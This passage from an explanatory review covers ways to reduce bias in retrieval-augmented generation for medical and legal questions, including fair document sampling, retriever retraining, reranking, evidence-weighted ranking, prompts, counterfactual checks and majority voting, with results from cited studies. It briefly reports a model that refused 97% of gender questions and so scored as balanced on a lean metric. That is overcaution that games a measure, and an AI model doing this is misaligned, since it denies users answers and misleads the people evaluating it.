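Lunardi and colleagues applied the same sampling method to identifying a patient's main procedure, using 4,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive-care patients. The table shows the results with five retrieved records. The exposure gap is the AWRF score (0 is ideal), and each accuracy figure for sampling is the average of the rates for men and women.

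| Retrieval | Accuracy | Exposure gap by sex | Exposure gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – |
| Five highest scores | 0.92 | 0.324 | 0.172 |
| Sampling, α = 8 | 0.88 | 0.287 | 0.171 |
| Sampling, α = 4 | 0.88 | 0.199 | 0.167 |
| Sampling, α = 1 | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.166 |

With the five highest-scoring records, the gap was 0.181 for religion and 0.218 for insurance. Lunardi and colleagues consider α = 4 with more than five records the best compromise. With five records, α = 4 cut the gap between the sexes by more than a third but caused about 40 extra wrong answers per 1,000 patients. At α = 1, retrieval no longer improved accuracy.

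Part of each gap arises because only five records are retrieved, and five records can't be split 57 to 43, the ratio of men to women in the data. Five records drawn at random would miss that ratio by about 0.18 on average, which is almost exactly the result at α = 1. Sampling had therefore removed all the systematic skew by sex, although the score was still far from 0. The gap for ethnicity hardly changed, so the ordinary ranking had probably added little skew there.

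The gap by sex also persisted when the system retrieved 100 records by score (0.221, compared with about 0.04 for random draws). The measure doesn't show which sex was underrepresented. The gap may arise because summaries match others from patients of the same sex, through words such as "he" or conditions that only one sex has. Each list would then be unbalanced even if women received their full share across all lists. For some conditions, patients of the same sex may also be the most informative comparison.

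The benefit to patients is unclear, because accuracy differed between groups by at most about 0.01 before any correction and by 0.00 to 0.02 after sampling. The design also made large disparities unlikely, because the generator received only the titles of procedures that similar patients had undergone, not their records. A system that reads whole records and recommends treatment might gain more from balanced exposure, or lose more from less relevant records.

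### Skewing the documents against the model's lean

Balanced documents don't guarantee balanced answers if the generator has a preference of its own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, proposed skewing the retrieved documents in the opposite direction. They describe the lean of the whole system with a linear equation:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the average lean of the answers, E is the lean of the retrieved documents, and L is the lean of the generator without documents, all on a scale from −1 to +1. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the generator follows the documents, and ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant text.

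Suppose a generator leans towards surgery with L = −0.5, its sensitivity is 0.8 and ε is 0. The answers balance when E = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ +0.63, so about 81% of the documents have to oppose surgery. If the sensitivity were only 0.4, E would have to be +1.25, which is impossible, so no choice of documents could balance the answers.

One study retrained copies of a small embedding model to favour documents about women or documents with conservative views. It tested these retrievers with six generators on questions that asked them to name a famous person or choose between two political statements. For all six, the bias of the answers changed almost linearly with the bias of the retriever. Without retrieval, every generator favoured men, with bias scores from −0.51 to −0.67, so the retriever usually had to favour women for the answers to be balanced. An embedding model with 109 million parameters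 could offset the bias of a generator with 405 billion. On political questions, the documents influenced the answers less, and balance was harder to reach.

Light retraining hardly affected the retriever's accuracy on a separate question set, but heavier retraining reduced it. The experiment used only one retrieved document per question, and each question allowed a correct answer from either group. A drawback in medicine is that a reader who checked the sources behind a balanced answer would find that most argued for one side. Developers would also have to remeasure L and s whenever they changed the generator.

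### Allowing for the position of each document

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to several documents. Each place p in the prompt gets its own weight, because generators pay more attention to some places than to others:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

The constant b is the part of the lean that doesn't depend on the documents. To estimate the weights, the researchers varied the mix of documents at each place, recorded the answers and fitted the equation to the results. If w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 0.3 and b is −0.2, the system can reach balance by giving group A the first place in 70% of questions and the second place in 50%.

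Their algorithm, FARO, then searches for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean between −0.1 and +0.1. It adds a bonus or penalty to each document's relevance score based on the document's group and place in the prompt, then finds the best arrangement for each question separately. It repeats this for 81 sizes of bonus or penalty and keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

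The tests covered four open models, two types of question (political and gender) and lists of two, three and five documents. The measured lean was within the limit in 17 of the 24 combinations. With five documents, Qwen's political lean shrank from −0.42 to −0.04, while Gemma's barely changed (−0.135 to −0.130).

Balancing the results reduced relevance more when the collection itself was uneven. On a scale where 1 is the most relevant possible list and 0 the least relevant among the top 20 candidates, the average was 0.93 for political questions, where the collection was evenly balanced, and 0.89 for gender questions, where far more documents were about men. The effect on answers is unknown because the questions had no single right answer to check them against.

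The study also shows that a measure of lean can hide refusals. Zhao and colleagues score a refusal as 0, so a model that refuses every question appears perfectly balanced. Without retrieval, Gemma refused 97% of the gender questions and scored −0.03. With one retrieved document, it refused only 14.5% and scored −0.67.

### Different corrections for different topics

A single correction can worsen bias on some topics while improving the overall average. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied questions where a man and a woman were both correct answers, so the right reply was "both". They measured how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman. Across nine topics, the gaps in favour of men and women nearly cancelled out, but the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was 1.69 percentage points.

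Their method trains a separate reranker for each topic:

1. Measure which sex the system favours on the topic.
2. Give the generator one retrieved document at a time and collect five replies from each.
3. Pair the documents so that one of each pair led to more replies naming the disfavoured sex.
4. Train the reranker to score that document higher, with a penalty for moving far from its original scores.

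This cut the average gap by 51%, from 1.69 to 0.83 points, with no loss of accuracy. On a second set of questions not used in training, the gap fell by 40%. A single reranker trained for all topics gave no improvement, because it followed the direction that most topics needed.

Medicine was the exception on the original questions, where its gap rose from 0.46 to 0.58 points. That is only about one extra lopsided reply in 800 questions, and medicine was not an exception on the second set. Park and colleagues suggest that the documents were too uninformative. A typical question asked who had died of a stroke, excluding Canadians, and biographies seldom give such details. The system answered only 17.7% of the medical questions correctly. The result suggests that reranking can do little when few documents bear on the question, but it doesn't show that clinical advice resists correction.

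The study also tested two simpler remedies. Retraining the retriever with Kim and colleagues' method lowered the average gap only from 1.69 to 1.62 points, because it pushed most topics towards men, including some that already favoured them. Balancing the retrieved documents by sex raised the gap to 1.93 points on the original questions but lowered it from 1.56 to 1.12 on the second set. The gap probably rose on the original questions because balancing swapped in documents about men and women who weren't the two candidates. A medical system could make the same mistake by filling a quota for Black patients with studies that don't concern the patient's condition.

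### False balance on settled questions

The most serious objection to stance quotas is that many medical and legal questions have a right answer. Suppose 50 retrieved documents address such a question, 46 of them correctly and four incorrectly. Five documents chosen without regard to stance would include 0.4 incorrect ones on average. A quota that reserves two places for each side would include two, even if they ranked 31st and 48th, raising the incorrect share from 8% to 40%. The experiments with pairs of web pages showed that one incorrect page beside a correct one can cancel the whole benefit of retrieval.

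Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to questions with no widely accepted answer. A working system would have to recognise those questions by itself. It couldn't safely do so by counting documents, because errors can outnumber corrections. In the collection of health pages that Amirshahi and colleagues used, only about 13% of the documents were helpful. Disagreement among documents is no more reliable as a signal, since documents often disagree even on settled subjects such as vaccine safety.

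A question can also be settled for some people and open for others. Large trials support lower blood-pressure targets for the kinds of patients they enrolled, but one of them, SPRINT, excluded people in nursing homes. A system that labelled the whole subject as settled would hide this uncertainty from a frail 85-year-old. Similarly, the tenant's question about withholding rent was settled within State A and looked disputed only because the retrieved sources came from different states.

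Excluding minority views is also risky, because accepted answers sometimes turn out to be wrong. For 12 years the standard formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for Black patients, and a system that showed only the accepted view would have left out criticism of it. An answer can mention such criticism without giving it equal space, but a quota of two documents per side weights both sides equally, and a list of five documents can't reflect a 95 to 5 split. The generator would need information about how strong each side's evidence is, as well as which side each document takes.

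### Ranking by agreement with research

A common reply to the false-balance objection is to weight documents by the quality of their evidence. *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG* (Upadhyay and Viviani, 2025) describes a search system that uses a simple version of this idea, ranking web pages partly by how well they agree with published research.

The system first searches PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and selects the ten sentences that best match the question. A language model turns these into a 64-word paragraph with references. The system then compares each web page d with that paragraph G:

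Accuracy score = 0.65 × stance(d, G) + 0.35 × cos(d, G)

Final score = 0.45 × topical relevance + 0.55 × accuracy score

Stance measures how much the page agrees with the paragraph, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1. A misleading page with a relevance of 0.9, a stance of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 gets a final score of 0.59. An accurate page with scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.77, so it ranks higher even though it matches the question less closely.

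Upadhyay and Viviani tested the system on two sets of health searches, one about COVID-19 and one about 50 medical conditions, using a measure that rewards pages for being both relevant and credible. For the top ten results, the best version scored 33% higher than BM25 on the COVID-19 searches and 41% higher on the others. It beat the best earlier system by 11% and 16%, respectively. The study didn't test whether a generator would write better answers from the reranked pages.

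Its own example shows that the model can misread a source. The question was whether 5G antennas cause COVID-19, and the selected sentences included passages about railway crossings and radio tags. One came from a survey on reasons for refusing vaccination, which had found no statistically significant difference between people's average answers. The model's paragraph cited that survey to say that no statistically significant evidence links 5G to the pandemic. The conclusion is true, but the survey doesn't support it. On a less familiar subject, a similar misreading could push accurate pages down the ranking.

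The method also treats agreement with a few published sentences as a sign of accuracy. It gives large trials no more weight than small ones, and it reproduces the gaps in the literature. For the antidepressant vilazodone, whose failed trials never appeared in journals, the paragraph would probably be too favourable, and the ranking would then favour pages that repeated the error. On a disputed question, a 64-word paragraph may take one side and make the search results more one-sided.

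Quotas and evidence weighting therefore suit different questions. A developer could apply a quota only where current guidelines or courts disagree, and use evidence weighting elsewhere. Neither study tested this combination, and someone would have to keep the list of disagreements up to date. Before using either method, a legal question-answering system also needs to exclude law from the wrong jurisdiction or period.

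### Adding missing sources

All these methods choose among documents already in the corpus, so they can't supply missing evidence. Filtering can't either, and in *Retrieval Shift* it solved only part of the demographic problem. A developer who wants a balanced corpus can remove documents from the larger side or add documents to the smaller one. If 80 documents favour a drug and 20 don't, removing 60 makes the numbers equal but discards most of the evidence. Kim and colleagues warn that filtering for balance can lose knowledge this way.

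Adding sources is better where they exist. With journal reports alone, a stance quota for vilazodone would have no trial report to put on the opposing side. If a developer added the FDA's review, the quota could include two successes and two failures. That would be much closer to the truth but would still understate the failures, which outnumber the successes five to two. Each passage would also need to state the dose, because it affects how much the missing trials matter.

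The evidence that such additions would change answers is indirect. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one-sided documents moved the stance score by more than 0.3 even though they made up less than a fifth of the material on a topic. Adding accurate documents from a neglected side could presumably move answers back by a similar amount. The results from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this, since balancing the two groups reduced relevance less where both had plenty of documents.

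Documents added for balance should contain new evidence. Ten summaries of one study would increase a classifier's count for one side or help fill a quota without adding any information. It is better to look for specific omissions, such as regulators' reviews, national guidelines in other languages and trial-court rulings from states with few published decisions. Whoever chooses the additions can also introduce bias, so it helps to set the inclusion rules before reading the documents' conclusions.

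Developers can't add evidence that doesn't exist, such as trials of ACE inhibitors in pregnancy or court decisions on a point that nobody has litigated, but they can record the gap in the corpus. A developer could attach each trial's eligibility criteria to every passage from its report, much as Reuter and colleagues attached document summaries to passages from contracts. If a trial excluded people like an 85-year-old in a nursing home, a generator answering a question about such a patient would then receive that fact along with the trial's result.

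A new document also has to rank high enough to be retrieved. Regulators' reviews are long and technical, while embedding retrievers favour short passages that repeat the question's words. A developer can test an addition by rerunning the relevant questions and counting how often the new source appears in the top k.

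## Balanced prompting and combining several answers

After the search, a developer can still change the instructions in the prompt, or ask the question several times and combine the answers. Neither method needs a new corpus or retriever, so a hospital or law firm can often try either on a system it has bought. But the generator still has to work from whatever the search returned.

### A sample prompt

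Balancing instructions usually ask the generator to weigh both sides, to ignore personal details that don't matter, or to report disagreement between sources. A prompt that combines them might read:

> Answer the question using only the numbered passages. Before answering, note what each passage concludes, whom it studied or which court decided it, and its date. If passages disagree, say so, and say whether different patients, places or dates explain the disagreement. If one side has stronger evidence, say which side and why. Let the person's sex, race or age affect the answer only where a passage gives a medical or legal reason. If every passage takes the same side, say that the search found no opposing evidence, not that none exists. If the passages do not cover someone like this person, say what is missing.

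The prompt doesn't require equal space for opposing views, because that would mislead readers on a settled question. It also allows for relevant differences between people, so a pregnant patient still gets the warning about ACE inhibitors.

Nobody has tested this exact wording. Used alone, similar instructions only partly corrected the skew on contested policy questions and only partly stopped DeepSeek from following past decisions.

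An instruction to ignore race also comes too late to affect the search. If the word "Hispanic" has filled the top five results with articles about Hispanic identity, the generator can disregard them but has nothing better to use. A developer could instead search with a neutral version of the question and show the generator the full one, but that search might miss the pregnancy warning. Searching with both versions and merging the results would avoid this but require a second search.

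### Evidence that the search never returned

A prompt can ask for conflicts that the documents don't contain. *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen* (Sahoo, Gagan N. and colleagues) describes a research competition entry that answered medical questions from PubMed abstracts. The team instructed GPT-4o to state conflicts explicitly and gave it an example sentence for doing so. They had also built a search for contradicting studies but ran out of time to connect it, so GPT-4o received only the ten abstracts from the ordinary search.

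In the automatic evaluation, none of the system's citations contradicted the sentence it accompanied. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to the missing evidence, not to an inability of GPT-4o to report dissent. The result doesn't confirm their explanation, because a balanced answer could also have no contradicting citations if it gave each opposing study its own sentence. Human assessors accepted the system's answers on 24 of 30 topics, the lowest result among the 17 systems they rated. The team suggests that one-sided evidence and a formulaic style may have contributed.

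Another task in the competition tested whether systems can find opposing evidence at all. According to Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, the organisers supplied 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. For each sentence, a system could return up to three new abstracts that supported it and three that contradicted it. The automatic evaluation used F1, which combines precision (the share of returned abstracts that are correct) with recall (the share of correct abstracts that the system returned):

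F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 67.7 out of 100 for supporting abstracts and only 15.7 for contradicting ones. When experts checked the results for ten questions, the organisers' simple baseline had the highest precision for contradicting abstracts, at 8.33%.

The task itself may explain some of the shortfall. Experts had already vetted the answers, and little research is likely to contradict a sentence saying, for example, that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis. The expert scoring also gives zero recall for any sentence that no judged abstract contradicts, so even a perfect system might fall far short of 100%.

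Contradictions are difficult to find because a claim and its denial share most of their words. Sahoo and colleagues retrieved 1,000 abstracts with BM25 and kept the sentences that contained a negative phrase such as "no evidence of". A language model then picked out the contradictions. On a labelled collection of 5,183 abstracts, this method placed contradicting evidence near the top of the results. On PubMed's 26.8 million abstracts, its F1 for contradictions was only 8.6, although this was the second-best score among the teams. The filter also misses contradictions that don't contain a negative phrase, such as a trial reporting that patients did worse after surgery.

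### Describing the conflict before answering

Even when the search finds both sides, the generator may handle them badly. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to work through the evidence in writing:

1. Mark each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and note its key fact.
2. Classify the set as consistent, complementary, divided in opinion, partly outdated or containing misinformation.
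3. Write an answer with citations, or refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

In law, it is important to distinguish outdated sources from sources that disagree about current law. In the earlier example of withheld rent, the older decisions from State A should not be treated as one side of a current dispute.

The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others, mostly general-knowledge questions. For 128 of the test questions, the documents could not support an answer, so the correct response was to refuse. The table gives the F1 score for refusals, here on a scale of 0 to 1, for the three models that the team also tested with other prompting methods.

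| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.255 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Instructions to take notes on each document | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Worked examples of the reasoning | 0.302 | 0.525 | 0.402 |
| Training, with detailed instructions | 0.926 | 0.826 | 0.911 |

Models instructed to take notes never refused to answer when they should have. Training changed whether models refused far more than it changed their answers. Trained models adopted the correct answer more often in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.781 with worked examples and 0.780 after training on handling each type of conflict appropriately. However, the judging models agreed only moderately with human reviewers on this measure.

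These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need less training to recognise missing evidence. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions. Each question came with two to four PubMed abstracts, and reviewers had confirmed how the findings related to one another. The models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that also named the type of conflict and explained how to handle it. The table shows the average share of answers that another model judged to have handled the evidence correctly.

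| Evidence in the abstracts | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Type of conflict and rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings agree | 1,440 | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Study conditions explain the disagreement | 901 | 85.8% | 87.2% |
| Nothing explains the disagreement | 780 | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| Abstracts do not answer the question | 481 | 78.3% | 87.9% |

The low 5.0% figure depends on a demanding rule. When a conflict in the evidence was unexplained, an answer passed only if it chose one main conclusion and justified the choice. For example, some rat studies found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, a kidney enzyme, while others found that ANP inhibits renin. The reviewers chose inhibition. An answer that only set out both findings would fail, though a reader who wanted a balanced account might prefer it. With the ordinary prompt, 80.3% of answers to these questions covered the main evidence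 and counterevidence.

Even when told the type of conflict, the models reached the same conclusion as the reviewers on only 4.1% to 33.9% of unexplained conflicts. In 69% of the failures, the model did not choose a main conclusion. Other failures are debatable. When asked about a gene variant and colorectal cancer, Gemini 3.6 Flash cited a meta-analysis among the abstracts and concluded that the variant lowers the risk. This counted as a failure because the reviewers had chosen the opposite conclusion.

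Compared with the ordinary prompt, the extra guidance, which pressed the model to choose, raised agreement with the reviewers on unexplained conflicts by only 0.9 points. The share of answers whose claims the abstracts supported fell by 3.8 points, and the share that were internally consistent fell by 6.0. A developer who wants readers to see a real dispute should probably not require the model to settle it.

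The models were also given the type of conflict, an advantage a working system wouldn't have. In a separate task, the models recognised only 50.6% of unexplained conflicts and wrongly attributed 34.9% to differences in study conditions. The sample prompt could encourage that mistake by asking whether different patients, places or dates explain a disagreement.

The researchers also gave one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the handling rules without telling it the type of conflict. Its average score for handling evidence rose only from 65.1% to 65.7%, and its agreement with the reviewers fell slightly. Having the model first extract each study's methods and findings did no better and used 2.41 times as many tokens (word fragments). The sample prompt's request for notes on each passage may therefore do little to improve accuracy, though the notes could still help a person check the answer. Templates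 generated the benchmark's questions, and many concern genes and laboratory findings, so the results may differ for questions about choosing between treatments.

### Checking an answer by changing the patient

Counterfactual checks use demographic perturbation to test a single answer. The system reruns the question with the patient's demographic group changed and compares the two answers. If they differ, it can warn the user, refer the question to a clinician or try again.

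*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) builds its versions of each emergency case from a description with no social or demographic details. The researchers add exactly one phrase, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leave the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. This avoids the garbled cases that heavier editing can produce.

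A changed answer still doesn't prove that the patient's group caused the change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1%. The difference could be due to chance. A check that swaps gender would therefore flag about one question in seven, mostly because the model is sensitive to wording. A flag would still be a useful sign that the answer is unreliable, but it wouldn't be evidence of bias.

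The researchers recommend comparing each demographic change with a rewording that alters a similar share of the text. They used this comparison to reanalyse an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on treatment decisions, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same approach found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect bias. The effect could still be larger in a RAG system, where the demographic change can also alter which documents are retrieved.

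Comparing only the final answers can miss smaller changes. If the model's probability of recommending a scan falls from 95% to 85% when the patient is a woman, it will usually recommend the scan both times. Yang, Levy and colleagues found that comparing probabilities detects such effects much better than counting changed answers, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

A model can answer consistently without understanding the medicine. For example, a model that ignores the patient's race may still fail to recognise which test result should change the treatment. Purkayastha and colleagues also asked models to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would alter its answer, and they treat this as a separate ability from answering correctly or consistently.

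### Voting across versions

A system can also take a majority vote over its answers to different versions of a question. For example, it could answer a four-option question seven times, changing only the description of the patient.

| Description | Answer |
|---|---|
| No details | B |
| Man | B |
| Woman | C |
| Black patient | C |
| White patient | B |
| Asian patient | B |
| Hispanic patient | D |

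B wins with four votes, so the system gives B to everyone. If B is correct, the vote fixes three wrong answers. If C is correct, everyone gets the wrong answer, including two patients who would otherwise have received the right one.

Voting therefore helps most when the system is usually right. On a yes-or-no question, if each version independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 29% of the time. In practice, the versions share a model and many documents, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting raises or lowers accuracy by less than in these examples.

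The same arithmetic can make answers to disputed questions more one-sided. If a system recommends surgery in 70% of its answers and physiotherapy in the rest, it would recommend surgery 87% of the time by taking the majority of seven independent answers. Voting can therefore increase answer-stage amplification even when it is used to remedy unequal treatment of patients. The system could avoid this by reporting the split instead of only the majority answer.

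### The results of Ji and colleagues

Ji and colleagues tested voting in medical RAG. They used four models and four sets of questions: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams), MMLU (a broad academic test) and the open-ended EquityMedQA. They compared five strategies, counting the ordinary system as one. The other four were:

- **Chain of thought:** the model writes out its reasoning before answering.
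- **Counterfactual filtering:** the system checks whether the answer stays consistent when the patient's demographics change.
- **Adversarial prompt refinement:** the prompt discourages the model from fixating on sensitive terms.
- **Majority vote:** the system combines answers from different demographic versions.

Ji and colleagues report the clearest benefits from the vote and counterfactual filtering. With the small model DeepSeek-R1-8B on MedMCQA, the vote raised accuracy from 18.7% to 22.9% and reduced demographic parity disparity from 0.13 to 0.07. The accuracy gap between majority and minority racial groups fell from about 9 percentage points to nearly 5.

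Other filters may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers removed only the vote from the full set of filters, they got these results for the same model:

| Question set and measure | With the vote | Without the vote |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, accuracy | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| MedMCQA, demographic parity disparity | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EquityMedQA, word overlap with reference answers | 48.0% | 46.1% |
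| EquityMedQA, demographic parity disparity | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On MedMCQA, the vote itself thus accounted for only 1.6 points of accuracy and 0.02 of disparity. Changing the retriever made a bigger difference in another test of the same model. With 15 passages, the disparity was 0.11 using BM25 and 0.07 using the embedding retriever Contriever, which also gave better answers. Contriever produced the fairer results, and its searches also changed more between patients (63.9% retrieval overlap, compared with 70.8% for BM25). Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 20 reduced the disparity by 0.02 with either retriever.

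### Two problems with the figures

MedMCQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model scored below that both before and after the vote, and the paper's discussion of its results doesn't explain why. Perhaps the scoring software could not read some of the answers and counted them as wrong. A model that always guessed, but gave a readable answer only three-quarters of the time, would score 18.75%, almost exactly the reported figure. Voting could then raise the score because at least one of several versions is likely to be readable. This is speculation, but accuracy could improve this way without better medical reasoning.

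Fairness figures are unreliable at this level of accuracy. If a model guessed the answers to 100 questions for each of four groups, with a 20% chance of getting each one right, the largest accuracy gap between any two groups would average about 0.08. A fall from 0.13 to 0.07 could reflect less noise rather than less bias, depending on how many questions each group had.

The remaining disparities of 0.07 and 0.08 that Ji and colleagues report are also puzzling. They describe the vote as combining outputs from several demographic perspectives. If every version of a question receives the winning answer, all groups are right or wrong together and the disparity must be zero. They may have held a separate vote for each group, or compared groups that had different questions. Their discussion doesn't resolve this either.

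If the vote worked as described, the disparity would also be useless for testing it. Accuracy would be a better measure, preferably compared with the accuracy of a vote over the same number of neutral rewordings. If both votes improved accuracy equally, the benefit would come from averaging out the model's sensitivity to wording rather than from anything to do with demographics.

### Differences that a vote can erase

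Ji and colleagues' warning about hidden clinical differences applies to pregnancy, for example. Suppose a system recommends an ACE inhibitor for six versions of a patient and a safer drug for the seventh, who is pregnant. The vote would discard the one answer that accounted for the pregnancy. In law, a system that votes across versions naming different states could tell a California employee that a noncompete clause binds them because most of the other states enforce such clauses.

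People in small or overlapping groups face a similar risk, because the vote's answer is based mostly on versions describing other people. Ji and colleagues found that error rates remained higher for some of these groups, such as Asian non-binary patients, even after they combined remedies. They suggested adaptive methods that use clinical knowledge but did not test any.

A developer could limit the vote to versions of the question that differ only in attributes a clinician or lawyer has judged irrelevant to that type of question. Pregnancy, kidney function, medication and jurisdiction should stay the same in every version. If nobody has made that judgement, showing a professional the conflicting answers would be safer than letting the majority decide.

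### The cost of extra calls

Voting across seven versions takes seven calls to the generator, and seven searches if each version gets its own documents. With 15 passages of 200 words per call, the generator reads about 21,000 words of evidence instead of 3,000. The calls can run at the same time, so the user does not have to wait seven times as long, but the operator still pays for all seven. Software can count multiple-choice votes, but open-ended answers need at least one more call, to a model that decides whether two paragraphs give the same advice.

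Writing out reasoning takes more computation even with a single call. Mishra and colleagues' trained models produced outputs about ten times as long as those of models trained to give only the answer.

The system could make fewer calls by asking two versions first and running the other five only if the first two disagreed. If they disagreed on 15% of questions, roughly the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers after a gender swap, the average would be 2 + (0.15 × 5) = 2.75 calls per question, more than 60% fewer than running all seven. However, this design would miss any error where the first two versions led to the same wrong answer.
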